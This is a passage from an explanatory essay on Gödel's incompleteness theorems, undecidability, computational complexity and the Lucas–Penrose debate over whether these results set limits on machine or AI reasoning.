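# Gödel's theorems, computational hardness and the limits of intelligence and prediction

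## What did Gödel, Turing and the complexity theorists show?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and rules that is rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions unsettled. Alan Turing proved in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) that there are well-defined questions that no computer program can answer. Since the 1970s, complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory a computation needs, have identified a large class of problems that computers can solve in principle but for which nobody has found a method that is fast on every input.

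People often argue from these results to limits on artificial intelligence. In the loosest version, Gödel showed that some truths are unprovable and a computer is a formal system, so there are truths no AI can reach. Popular accounts supply the first step, as in the title of Bischoff's *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven* (2026). In a more technical version, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita argues from Gödel and several related theorems that no algorithm can fully certify the safety of an AGI, by which he means a system able to express every computable function and to rewrite itself without limit. Judging such arguments requires the exact wording of the theorems, because they are narrower than "not everything can be proven" in some respects and harder to get around in others.

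### Formal systems

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that let a computer check whether a text is a valid proof. There can be infinitely many axioms, provided a program can recognise them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has infinitely many because its principle of induction yields one axiom for every formula. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for practically all ordinary mathematics.

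Since a program can check proofs, a program can also find them, though very slowly. It lists every possible text in order of length, checks each one, and prints the conclusion of every text that is a valid proof. It eventually prints every theorem of the system. Much of what Gödel and Turing proved depends on this fact.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either that statement or its negation. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The converse fails because a system can prove false statements without ever contradicting itself.

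Completeness was a reasonable hope. In 1921 the mathematician David Hilbert launched a programme to write all of mathematics into an axiomatic system and prove it consistent. He assumed that number theory was complete, as Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. Some nontrivial theories are complete, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers and Euclidean geometry, in Alfred Tarski's formulation. A program can settle every statement in these theories.

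### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program can show that it stops but not that it never will, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day. A general method would be very valuable. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run for ever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so applying the method to it once would settle the conjecture.

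The lecture notes for CS 70 (2019), a computer science course at Berkeley, call the hoped-for tester TestHalt. The proof that it cannot exist takes four steps.

1. Suppose TestHalt exists. Given the text of any program P and any input x, it always finishes, with "yes" if P stops on x and "no" if P runs for ever.
2. Write a second program, D, that uses it. D takes the text of a program P and calls TestHalt on P, with P's own text as the input. If the answer is "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "no", D stops.
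3. Now run D on its own text. If TestHalt answers "yes, D stops", then D loops. If TestHalt answers "no, D loops", then D stops.
4. Either way TestHalt is wrong about D, which contradicts step 1. So no such program exists.

(There is nothing improper about giving a program its own text. A word counter can count the words in its own source file.)

This is called a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Each row is a program, and each column is the text of a program used as input. The entries are invented.

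| | text of P₁ | text of P₂ | text of P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | stops | loops | stops |
| P₂ | loops | loops | stops |
| P₃ | stops | stops | stops |
| D | loops | stops | loops |

D reverses every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from P₁ in the first column, from P₂ in the second, and so on. D is therefore not on the list, and if the list contains every program, D is not a program. But D would be a program if TestHalt were one, so TestHalt cannot be a program.

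The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single program answers it correctly in every case. For one particular P and x, however, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. For any candidate for TestHalt, steps 2 and 3 produce a specific program on which the candidate either answers wrongly or never answers, but they do not show that the candidate fails on any program that people care about.

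The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop for ever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for such a machine, but this test can take far too long to run. With 300 bits, the number of steps already exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe.

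### From halting to incompleteness

A form of Gödel's first theorem follows quickly from the undecidability of the halting problem, by an argument that Aaronson describes in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*. Let F be a sound formal system whose language can express statements of the form "program P halts on input x". Suppose F could prove or disprove every such statement. Then we could find out whether P halts on x by listing the proofs of F until one showed either that P halts on x or that it does not. Such a proof would eventually appear, and its conclusion would be true because F is sound. This procedure would be TestHalt, which cannot exist, so there is at least one such statement that F can neither prove nor disprove.

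If program P halts, its whole run is a finite calculation, which a system with even a little arithmetic can verify line by line. So if F cannot settle whether P halts, P must run for ever, and F cannot prove the true statement that P never stops.

Gödel proved a stronger result five years before Turing's paper, by a different method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it in the form logicians now use: any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. This means F can neither prove nor disprove some statement in its language. Such a statement is called independent of F. Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, is enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

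Gödel's proof constructs such a statement explicitly. He first gave every symbol a number and then packed strings of symbols into single numbers by means of prime powers. In his scheme "0" has the code 1 and "f", the sign for "the next number after", has the code 3, so the string "f0", which stands for the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Proofs are strings of formulas, so they have numbers too, and "x is the number of a proof of the formula with number y" turns into a statement of plain arithmetic, complicated but checkable. A further construction, the diagonal lemma, then yields a sentence G for which F proves

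G ↔ "no number is the number of a proof of G in F".

This is the Gödel sentence of F. People usually paraphrase it as "I am not provable in F". The paraphrase is useful but loose, because F proves only that the sentence is equivalent to the statement that the sentence is not provable in F.

Suppose F proved G. A proof is a finite object that F can verify, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. By the equivalence, that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Hence a consistent F does not prove G. Since G is equivalent to the statement that F does not prove G, G is true if F is consistent.

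The other half of the theorem, that F cannot disprove G, needs more than consistency. Suppose F proved the negation of G, and with it that a proof of G exists. No such proof exists, and F can prove of each number that it does not encode one. F would then be unsound, but not inconsistent, because no single case contradicts the general claim that a proof exists. Gödel excluded this possibility by assuming a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, in effect "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". If F proved or disproved Rosser's sentence, there would be only finitely many rival texts to check, so a false claim about them would lead to a contradiction.

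### The second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The system must include slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, including some induction. The idea is easiest to see with programs, and *Godel Second Incompleteness Theorem by Turing Machines* gives a similar argument to the one here. Let M be a program that takes the text of a program P, searches through the proofs of F for a proof that P never halts on its own text, and stops if it finds one. The next step is to run M on its own text.

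If F proves that M never halts on M, M finds the proof and halts. F can verify that finite run, so F also proves that M halts on M, and F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, M never halts on M. This reasoning is simple enough to formalise inside F, so F itself proves "if F is consistent, then M never halts on M". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove that M never halts on M, and by the first step F would be inconsistent.

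For Hilbert this was worse news than the first theorem, because a consistency proof by elementary means was the point of the whole programme. It does not follow that the consistency of arithmetic is unknowable. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936, using a principle that arithmetic itself cannot supply. Nor would a system's proof of its own consistency have been worth much as evidence, given that an inconsistent system proves every statement, that one included. (Löb's theorem of 1955 is a close relative, about systems that reason on their own proofs.)

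### What "unprovable" means

Gödel's theorems are about provability in a given system F. If F cannot prove a statement, adding that statement as an axiom trivially gives another system that can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats "there are truths that cannot be proved" as a common misunderstanding. Popular accounts of the result are often more careful than their titles. Wolchover's *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (2026), for example, correctly refers to true statements that do not follow from "those axioms".

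Adding G to F still leaves the system incomplete, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. If we add that sentence too, or write a program that keeps adding them forever, the theorem applies again, because a computer can still check the proofs. Choosing better axioms does not help either. The fact that unprovability is relative to a system matters somewhat for ZFC, because a proof of an arithmetical truth that ZFC cannot prove would have to use principles that mathematicians do not currently regard as beyond dispute.

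Confusing two meanings of "undecidable" causes further misunderstanding. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* (2020) gives both the continuum hypothesis, a single statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and the halting problem as examples of the undecidable. The continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, so one particular system can neither prove nor disprove it. The halting problem is undecidable in Turing's sense, which means that no program correctly answers all of its infinitely many questions. Turing's sense cannot apply to a single question such as the continuum hypothesis.

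### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that nearly every other question about what a program does is undecidable, like halting. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some but not all programs have it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a halting tester. Suppose the property is "doubles every number it receives", and suppose a program Check decides it. To find out whether a program P halts on input x, we can write a new program T that, on any input n, first runs P on x, discards the result, and then outputs 2n. If P halts on x, T doubles every number. If P does not halt, T never reaches the doubling step and outputs nothing. We could therefore use Check on T to find out whether P halts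 on x, and since no halting tester exists, Check cannot exist either. The same argument works for any behaviour that differs from never producing an output. If the never-ending program has the property in question, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

Rice also showed that considering only programs that are sure to finish on every input does not help if the property concerns the whole set of outputs they can produce. The theorem still leaves several ways to check programs. It does not cover properties of a program's text, and anyone can count a program's lines or check that it contains no instruction to delete files. A tool can err on one side only, as when a compiler rejects every program with a certain kind of fault and a few harmless ones. Programmers can also write a program together with a proof that it does what it should. Finally, the theorem rules out only a general method.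 Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

### The Church–Turing thesis

Strictly speaking, these theorems are about Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Going from "no Turing machine can do this" to "no mechanical method can do this" requires the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil could follow, without insight or ingenuity, to reach a result in a finite number of steps.

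The Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem because one of the two notions it equates, that of an effective method, is informal. The logician Emil Post called it a "working hypothesis" that needs continual verification. The evidence for it is very good. Every effective method that anyone has examined can be run on a Turing machine, and very different definitions of computability, from Alonzo Church's lambda calculus to register machines, yield exactly the same functions. Turing also argued from the limits of a human clerk, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in a limited stretch of paper at a glance, and pass through finitely many states of mind. Gödel found this analysis convincing, though Church's had not persuaded him, and he credited it with making his own theorem fully general because it settled what "formal system" means.

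The thesis is about rule-following. It does not imply that a Turing machine could reproduce everything a brain or a storm does, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### P, NP and the worst case

A problem can be decidable and still take too long to solve in practice. Complexity theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short justification that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP.

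The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can come out true. Here is a small case, with ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z)

The answer is yes, because all four clauses hold when x is true and y and z are false. The first and third hold because x is true, the second because y is false, and the fourth because z is false. This solution is quick to check, and it was also easy to find because three variables allow only eight combinations. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try, but a proposed solution is still easy to check.

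A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, a school may want to fit its exams into three slots so that no pupil has two at once. One variable stands for "history is in slot A", another for "history is in slot B", and so on. A clause for each exam requires it to be in A or B or C. Other clauses keep two exams that share a pupil out of the same slot. The formula can be true exactly when a timetable exists, so a fast method for 3-SAT would also give a fast method for timetabling. This translation shows that 3-SAT is at least as hard as timetabling. Showing that timetabling is hard requires a translation from 3-SAT into timetabling, which also exists.

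A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, so if any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP does, and P equals NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) calls it the prototype from which the other problems of its kind derive. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved or disproved this. The question dates from 1971 and is the youngest of the seven in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. In October 2026, an algorithm for 3-SAT refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the algorithm still needs more than polynomial time, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

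Calling an NP-hard problem "intractable" assumes that P and NP differ. The term also refers only to the worst case. A method counts as fast only if it is fast on every input, so one that is slow on a single family of formulas does not qualify, even if it solves all the others quickly.

### Four checks

Attempts to derive limits on intelligence or prediction from these theorems tend to fail in one of four ways, and each suggests a question to ask about such an argument.

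A Gödel sentence is constructed for a particular formal system, and a stronger system can prove it. Anyone who treats a mathematician or an AI as a single system F therefore has to explain why F stays the same while the mathematician or AI reads, experiments and adopts new axioms. But if one program generates all the new axioms in advance, the original system and those axioms together form a single formal system, to which Gödel's theorem applies.

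Undecidability and Rice's theorem rule out a method that works for every program, but individual programs can still be easy to analyze, such as one that prints one word and stops. To conclude that nobody can establish what a particular program will do, one needs a reason specific to that program.

Some tasks need a guarantee, while others need only frequent success. A tester that runs each program for up to a million steps, then reports "halts" if the program has stopped and "don't know" otherwise, never gives a wrong answer, and it may be all that a programmer wants. When an opponent chooses the inputs, as in computer security, they will pick the rare bad cases, so a high success rate on ordinary inputs is worth much less.

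An approximate answer can be easier to find than an exact one. Deciding whether all the clauses of a 3-SAT formula can be satisfied together is NP-hard. But if each clause has three different variables, it fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so setting every variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average, without any search. Accepting an approximate answer does not always help, because guaranteeing any fixed share above seven-eighths on every satisfiable formula is also NP-hard.

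## Do Gödel's theorems show that human minds can do what no machine can?

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's first theorem refutes mechanism, the view that a mind is a kind of machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reached the same conclusion in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, by a new argument, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He inferred that the brain must rely on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a person, even in principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*). Most philosophers and logicians are unconvinced, but they disagree about what is wrong with the argument, as Cheng observes in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019).

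### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and operations. The arithmetical statements that it can output as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that is to serve as a model of the mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and F must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot output that sentence as true.
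4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. Steps 1 to 5 work against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and Lucas then points to its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence as an axiom, or add a rule that keeps adding such sentences, but the result is a new machine with its own Gödel sentence. Lucas granted that machines might outdo people at nearly everything else. But he was asking whether a mind and a machine could be the same, and even one trivial difference would show that they are not.

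### Who can see that the Gödel sentence is true?

Most critics attack step 4. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. By this objection, Lucas has no advantage over the machine unless he can assert outright that F is consistent.

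He can do so for Peano arithmetic with as much confidence as anyone, but it can be very hard for other systems. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, adds the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The new system is consistent if the hypothesis is true and inconsistent if it is false, because a finite calculation would then refute it. So anyone who could see whether the system is consistent could settle the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could do when Koellner wrote. To win every round of the game, Lucas would have to judge the consistency of every formal system correctly. No program can do that, so crediting Lucas with the ability assumes from the start that he is not a machine.

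Suppose instead that Lucas does not judge consistency and simply replies to each machine with its Gödel sentence. Some machines will be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence, which is therefore false, and Lucas will have asserted it. Cheng gives a proof, due to Stanisław Krajewski, that any fixed procedure for playing the game fails in this way. Suppose the procedure supplies, for every consistent machine, a statement that the machine does not output, and that all these statements are consistent with each other. Some program lists them along with everything that follows from them. This program is itself a consistent machine, so the procedure must supply a statement that the program does not output. But the program outputs every statement the procedure supplies, so the statements must contradict each other.

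Lucas saw that his argument had to assume consistency, and he defended the assumption. He wrote that Gödel's second theorem rules out a formal proof of a system's consistency inside the system, but not an informal argument from outside it. He added that people must take their own consistency for granted to think at all, and that they can resolve to remove any contradiction they find.

Lucas can resolve to remove contradictions from his beliefs without knowing that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy. He also needs to know that the program the mechanist gives him, which may be very long, is consistent. Even if he is sure that he himself is consistent, he can't infer that the program is too unless he already knows that it is his own.

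### Machines that make mistakes

Step 2 requires the machine to be consistent. In 1950 Turing replied to arguments of this kind that people also get things wrong, and that each human victory is over one machine, not all machines at once. Lucas answered the second point by saying that a model of the mind has to be one particular machine. The first point is harder to dismiss, because a machine that sometimes errs may contradict itself, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be inconsistent machines.

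Lucas objected that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people accept some statements and reject others, and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He wrote that human beings are "not so much inconsistent as fallible". This fairly answers Putnam's suggestion taken literally, but a machine can be fallible in the same way. The logician Hartley Rogers had described a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction.

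Lucas thought that he could find a Gödel sentence for this machine as well, because it too follows definite rules. That does not follow. Gödel's theorem is about systems whose theorems a program can list, and in general no program can list exactly the statements that such a machine will keep for good, since a contradiction may turn up later. A machine of this type can even be designed so that its final opinions are both consistent and complete, which is impossible for a formal system with enough arithmetic. The price is that nobody can tell which of its opinions are final, and that some of them may be false. (Lucas noticed the second problem. The machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence.)

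### Gödel's disjunction

Ten years before Lucas, Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture, which Koellner quotes, he argued that at least one of two things must be true, and possibly both. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about whole-number equations, which no proof a human mind can conceive could settle.

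Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that an idealised human mind could prove, given unlimited time and memory and no slips of attention. Suppose that everything in K is true. If no formal system has exactly K as its theorems, the mind surpasses every machine, in the sense that no machine produces exactly what the mind can prove. If some formal system does, that system is sound, so by the first theorem there is an arithmetical truth that it can neither prove nor disprove. The idealised mind can prove only what the system proves, so it can never settle that truth either.

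Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and there is a broad consensus that his argument for it works. He thought both alternatives count against materialism. The first seemed to him to imply that the mind is more than the brain, and the second that mathematical objects exist independently of us, because if we had created them, we would know all their properties. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he had proved either claim.

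He also saw where a proof of the first would fail. Anyone who knows with certainty that the axioms of F are correct also knows that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. So nobody can know with certainty both that F is correct and that it contains all the mathematics they could ever prove. But such an F could still exist without anyone being able to recognise it as correct.

### A machine that does not know which machine it is

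Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967) that we may be machines that cannot identify their own program. We would then be unable to see that our own Gödel sentence is true, because we could not recognise it as ours even if someone showed it to us.

Koellner sets out the logic of this reply in a formal system called EAT, which is Peano arithmetic plus axioms about truth and about what an ideal human mind can prove. The axioms are deliberately favorable to Lucas. The ideal mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It can combine any two things it knows, it knows nothing false, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. He also settled the first and third of the claims below, and Timothy Carlson settled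 the second in 2000.

| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the ideal mind can prove | Consistent |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine produces exactly what it can prove | Consistent |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows to produce exactly what it can prove | Contradictory |

Someone can know that one of the people in a room is a spy without knowing which one. In the same way, the ideal mind may know that it is a machine, but it cannot know which machine it is. Lucas's reasoning refutes the claim in the bottom row, but he concludes that the claim in the top row is false. Since the top claim is consistent with EAT, no argument that uses only EAT's assumptions can refute it, and Koellner finds it hard to see what further assumption Lucas was relying on.

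### Penrose's first argument

Penrose was more careful than Lucas. In *Shadows of the Mind* he first argued that mathematicians do not establish truths using any algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), and so does Koellner. But mathematicians might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, so Penrose had to rule that out.

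He did so by breaking F down into axioms and rules of inference. He argued that we could surely see that each axiom is true, and that it is implausible that our mathematics depends on rules we would find dubious on inspection. If we can check the axioms and the rules, we can know that F is sound.

Chalmers thinks that this misrepresents what an AI might be. F could be a simulation of a whole brain, a very large computation that takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". There is always a system of axioms and rules that yields the same theorems, but its rules may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they were valid. He gave connectionist networks (the ancestors of today's language models) as examples of existing programs that do not break down into axioms and rules. Evidence from neuroscience would not save Penrose's argument either.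 If people found out from brain scans that they were F, they would be using information from outside F, and F plus outside information can prove more than F alone without contradiction.

### Penrose's second argument

The later argument, near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, does not require anyone to inspect F. Most commentators missed it at first, and Chalmers found it much more interesting than the earlier one. Penrose's 1996 version goes roughly as follows.

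1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the statements I can establish are exactly the theorems of F.
2. Whatever I can establish is true, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On this supposition the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. A sound system is consistent, so on this supposition the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have now established a conditional: if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
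5. If I am F, then F can prove everything that I can establish, including this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. So I am not F, and since F could have been any formal system, I am not a machine.

This gets round Benacerraf's reply, because "I am F" enters only as a supposition and nobody has to know that it is true.

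Chalmers argues that the trouble comes from step 2, where the thinker is certain of being sound, and has nothing to do with machines. To show this, he derives a contradiction without mentioning F. He considers any thinker who can do basic arithmetic and is aware of reasoning logically. He assumes that whenever the thinker is certain of something, they are also certain of being certain of it, and that they are certain of never believing a contradiction. Gödel's construction gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "I am not certain of G".

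If the thinker were certain of G, they would also be certain of "I am certain of G", by self-awareness, and of "I am not certain of G", because that is equivalent to G. These two statements contradict each other. The thinker can work this out and is certain of never believing a contradiction, so they conclude "I am not certain of G". But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so the thinker is now certain of G and believes the contradiction.

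The derivation applies equally to a computer, a brain with exotic physics and an immaterial soul, so the contradiction Penrose reaches does not refute the assumption that he is a formal system. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but cannot be unassailably certain of it.

Logicians have since located the problem more exactly. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern formalises the argument line by line and finds that it needs two principles about absolute provability, which means provability by any method open to the ideal mind. One is that everything absolutely provable is true, and the other is that once we have proved a statement, we may assert that it is absolutely provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these harmless-looking principles are inconsistent with each other when they apply without restriction, even on top of a system as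 weak as Robinson arithmetic. Since anything follows from inconsistent principles, one can derive from them both that the mind is not a machine and that it is.

Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) examines whether Penrose's argument could survive with restricted principles. The argument has to use a notion of truth that applies to statements about knowledge, such as "I am F". A notion that broad also applies to statements about truth, and so invites the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Koellner uses a system called DTK, which deals with the paradox by separating determinate sentences, those with a definite truth value, from the rest. All arithmetical sentences are determinate. DTK allows the step from a statement to "this statement is true", or from a proof of it to "this statement is known", only if the statement is determinate. "I am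 F" is not determinate when it covers everything the mind can know and not just arithmetic, so Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. The system proves Gödel's disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half.

Some philosophers still think that part of the argument against mechanism can be saved. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, show that if a formal system matches the ideal mind on all of arithmetic, there is a determinate statement outside arithmetic that the mind can know and the system cannot prove. In that sense, no formal system coincides with the mind. They call this a difference rather than a superiority, because their theorem allows for a machine that proves arithmetical statements that humans cannot establish. If there is such a machine, people cannot know that it is consistent. Their proof also assumes that human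 knowledge obeys the principles of DTK, so a mechanist who doubts this has no reason to accept the result.

### What the critics agree on

Critics generally agree that the incompleteness theorems alone do not show that the mind surpasses every machine. They also generally agree that Lucas was not justified in assuming he could tell whether any system the mechanist produced was consistent.

They disagree about how much depends on human error. Turing's reply relies on it, but Chalmers deliberately avoids it, because if error were the argument's only flaw, no sound machine could ever match human arithmetic, which he finds implausible. In response to the second argument, Chalmers gives up certainty about one's own soundness, while Koellner restricts the principles for truth and knowledge to determinate statements. Some doubt that the question makes sense at all. Stern doubts that anyone can say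 anything coherent about absolute provability, and Koellner accepts the idealised mind for the sake of argument but doubts the terms of the debate. Cheng reports Koellner's final view that the two halves of Gödel's disjunction either have no definite meaning or are themselves about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as we are likely to find.

### "Penrose will never affirm this statement"

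Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, illustrates what is odd about this whole family of arguments with the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement". The sentence is false if Penrose ever affirms it and true if he never does. So as long as he avoids affirming a falsehood, it is a truth that he cannot affirm, although his colleagues can easily affirm it, and so can a simple program that prints it.

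Nobody would conclude that the program has an insight Penrose lacks, since he can follow the reasoning as well as anyone. He cannot affirm the sentence because it is about what he affirms, and anyone else would be in the same position if the sentence named them instead. A machine's inability to output its Gödel sentence is similar, so it is poor evidence that the machine lacks a power people have.

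Penrose could reply that the English sentence is only a word game, whereas a Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic. Aaronson answers that if the human brain has a finite description, we could in principle construct a mathematical statement of the same kind for Penrose. Penrose denies that any computation captures what his brain does, but he cannot assume this, since it is what he set out to prove. The parallel does not show that people are machines either.

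Aaronson thinks the argument does support a weaker conclusion, that anyone who has an AI's code can expose it as an automaton, however clever it seems. This doesn't require Gödel's theorems, because running the code and checking that it predicts the AI's responses is enough. On this view, the important question is whether other people can get hold of the program that a mind or machine follows.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

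A recent theorem shows that people have an advantage over certain AI systems, under precise definitions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) consider systems that may answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties of these systems.

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
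- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. Their grounds may be a proof, a good track record or a mixture of the two, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three properties. The main example is program verification, where the task is determining whether a given program stops on every input.

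Suppose for simplicity that the AI system, A, always gives an answer and gives the same one each time. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, Gödel_program, that queries A about whether Gödel_program is well-behaved. The program loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A answers anything else.

If A answered "well-behaved", Gödel_program would loop, and if A answered "not well-behaved", it would stop, so both answers would be wrong. If A is accurate, it therefore answers "don't know", and the program stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning to conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. They have solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A does not reason at human level.

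The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. In that version, instead of running A, the program takes as input another program P and a purported record of A's work on P. It checks the record line by line, which always takes a finite time. If the record is valid and ends with A classifying P as well-behaved, the program runs P on this same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, any P that it classifies as well-behaved will stop, so the program always stops. But an accurate A can never classify this program as well-behaved. If it did, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that classification, and its output would have to equal itself with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

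Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding a route through a network. In a version with a time limit, they construct a program that does not stop within T steps. Asked whether this program stops in time, an accurate A must answer "don't know" unless A works for nearly T steps, but people who trust A have a short proof of the answer, however large T is. The limit remains if A's probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such an A always finishes, it always abstains on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

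The human advantage lies in what people may assume rather than in their ability to reason. A can itself prove that if A is accurate, Gödel_program is well-behaved. People get from there to the unconditional answer by adding the premise that A is accurate, which the definition of trust lets them assume without proof. Their solution is therefore "provably correct" only in the sense that it follows from an assumption that might be false. Putnam made the same point against Lucas, but here the assumption is an explicit part of the theorem.

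The human can certify Gödel_program partly because of the extra premise, but also because the program reacts to A's answers and not to the human's. Giving A the same premise would not help. If A assumed its own accuracy and answered "well-behaved" on that basis, Gödel_program would loop and the answer would be wrong. A second AI that trusted A could certify the program just as well as the human, because the program does not react to the second AI's answers either. In the simple version, nobody needs to trust A, because the program takes no input and an onlooker can run it and watch it stop.

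Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior overall, and they distinguish their result from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, which was meant to apply to every machine. They note that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. Developers could also train a successor to A that handles A's Gödel_program, but the successor would have its own Gödel_program. They also speculate that programs that call the AI with questions about themselves may not be far-fetched once AI systems are widely used.

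The result seems to show a limit of machines in particular because of how they define human-level reasoning. Their definition requires a system to solve every instance that any human can solve, including one built around the system's own answers. People might not meet that standard either. If a program could reproduce the answers of a careful mathematician whose colleagues trust her never to be wrong, the same proof would show that she does not reason at human level.

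## Has incompleteness stopped computers from solving open problems in mathematics?

In 2026 AI systems solved several hundred open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no sign that incompleteness stopped them from solving the rest. Gödel's first theorem guarantees that independent statements exist, but we can't infer from it how often mathematicians will come across one.

### Known independent statements

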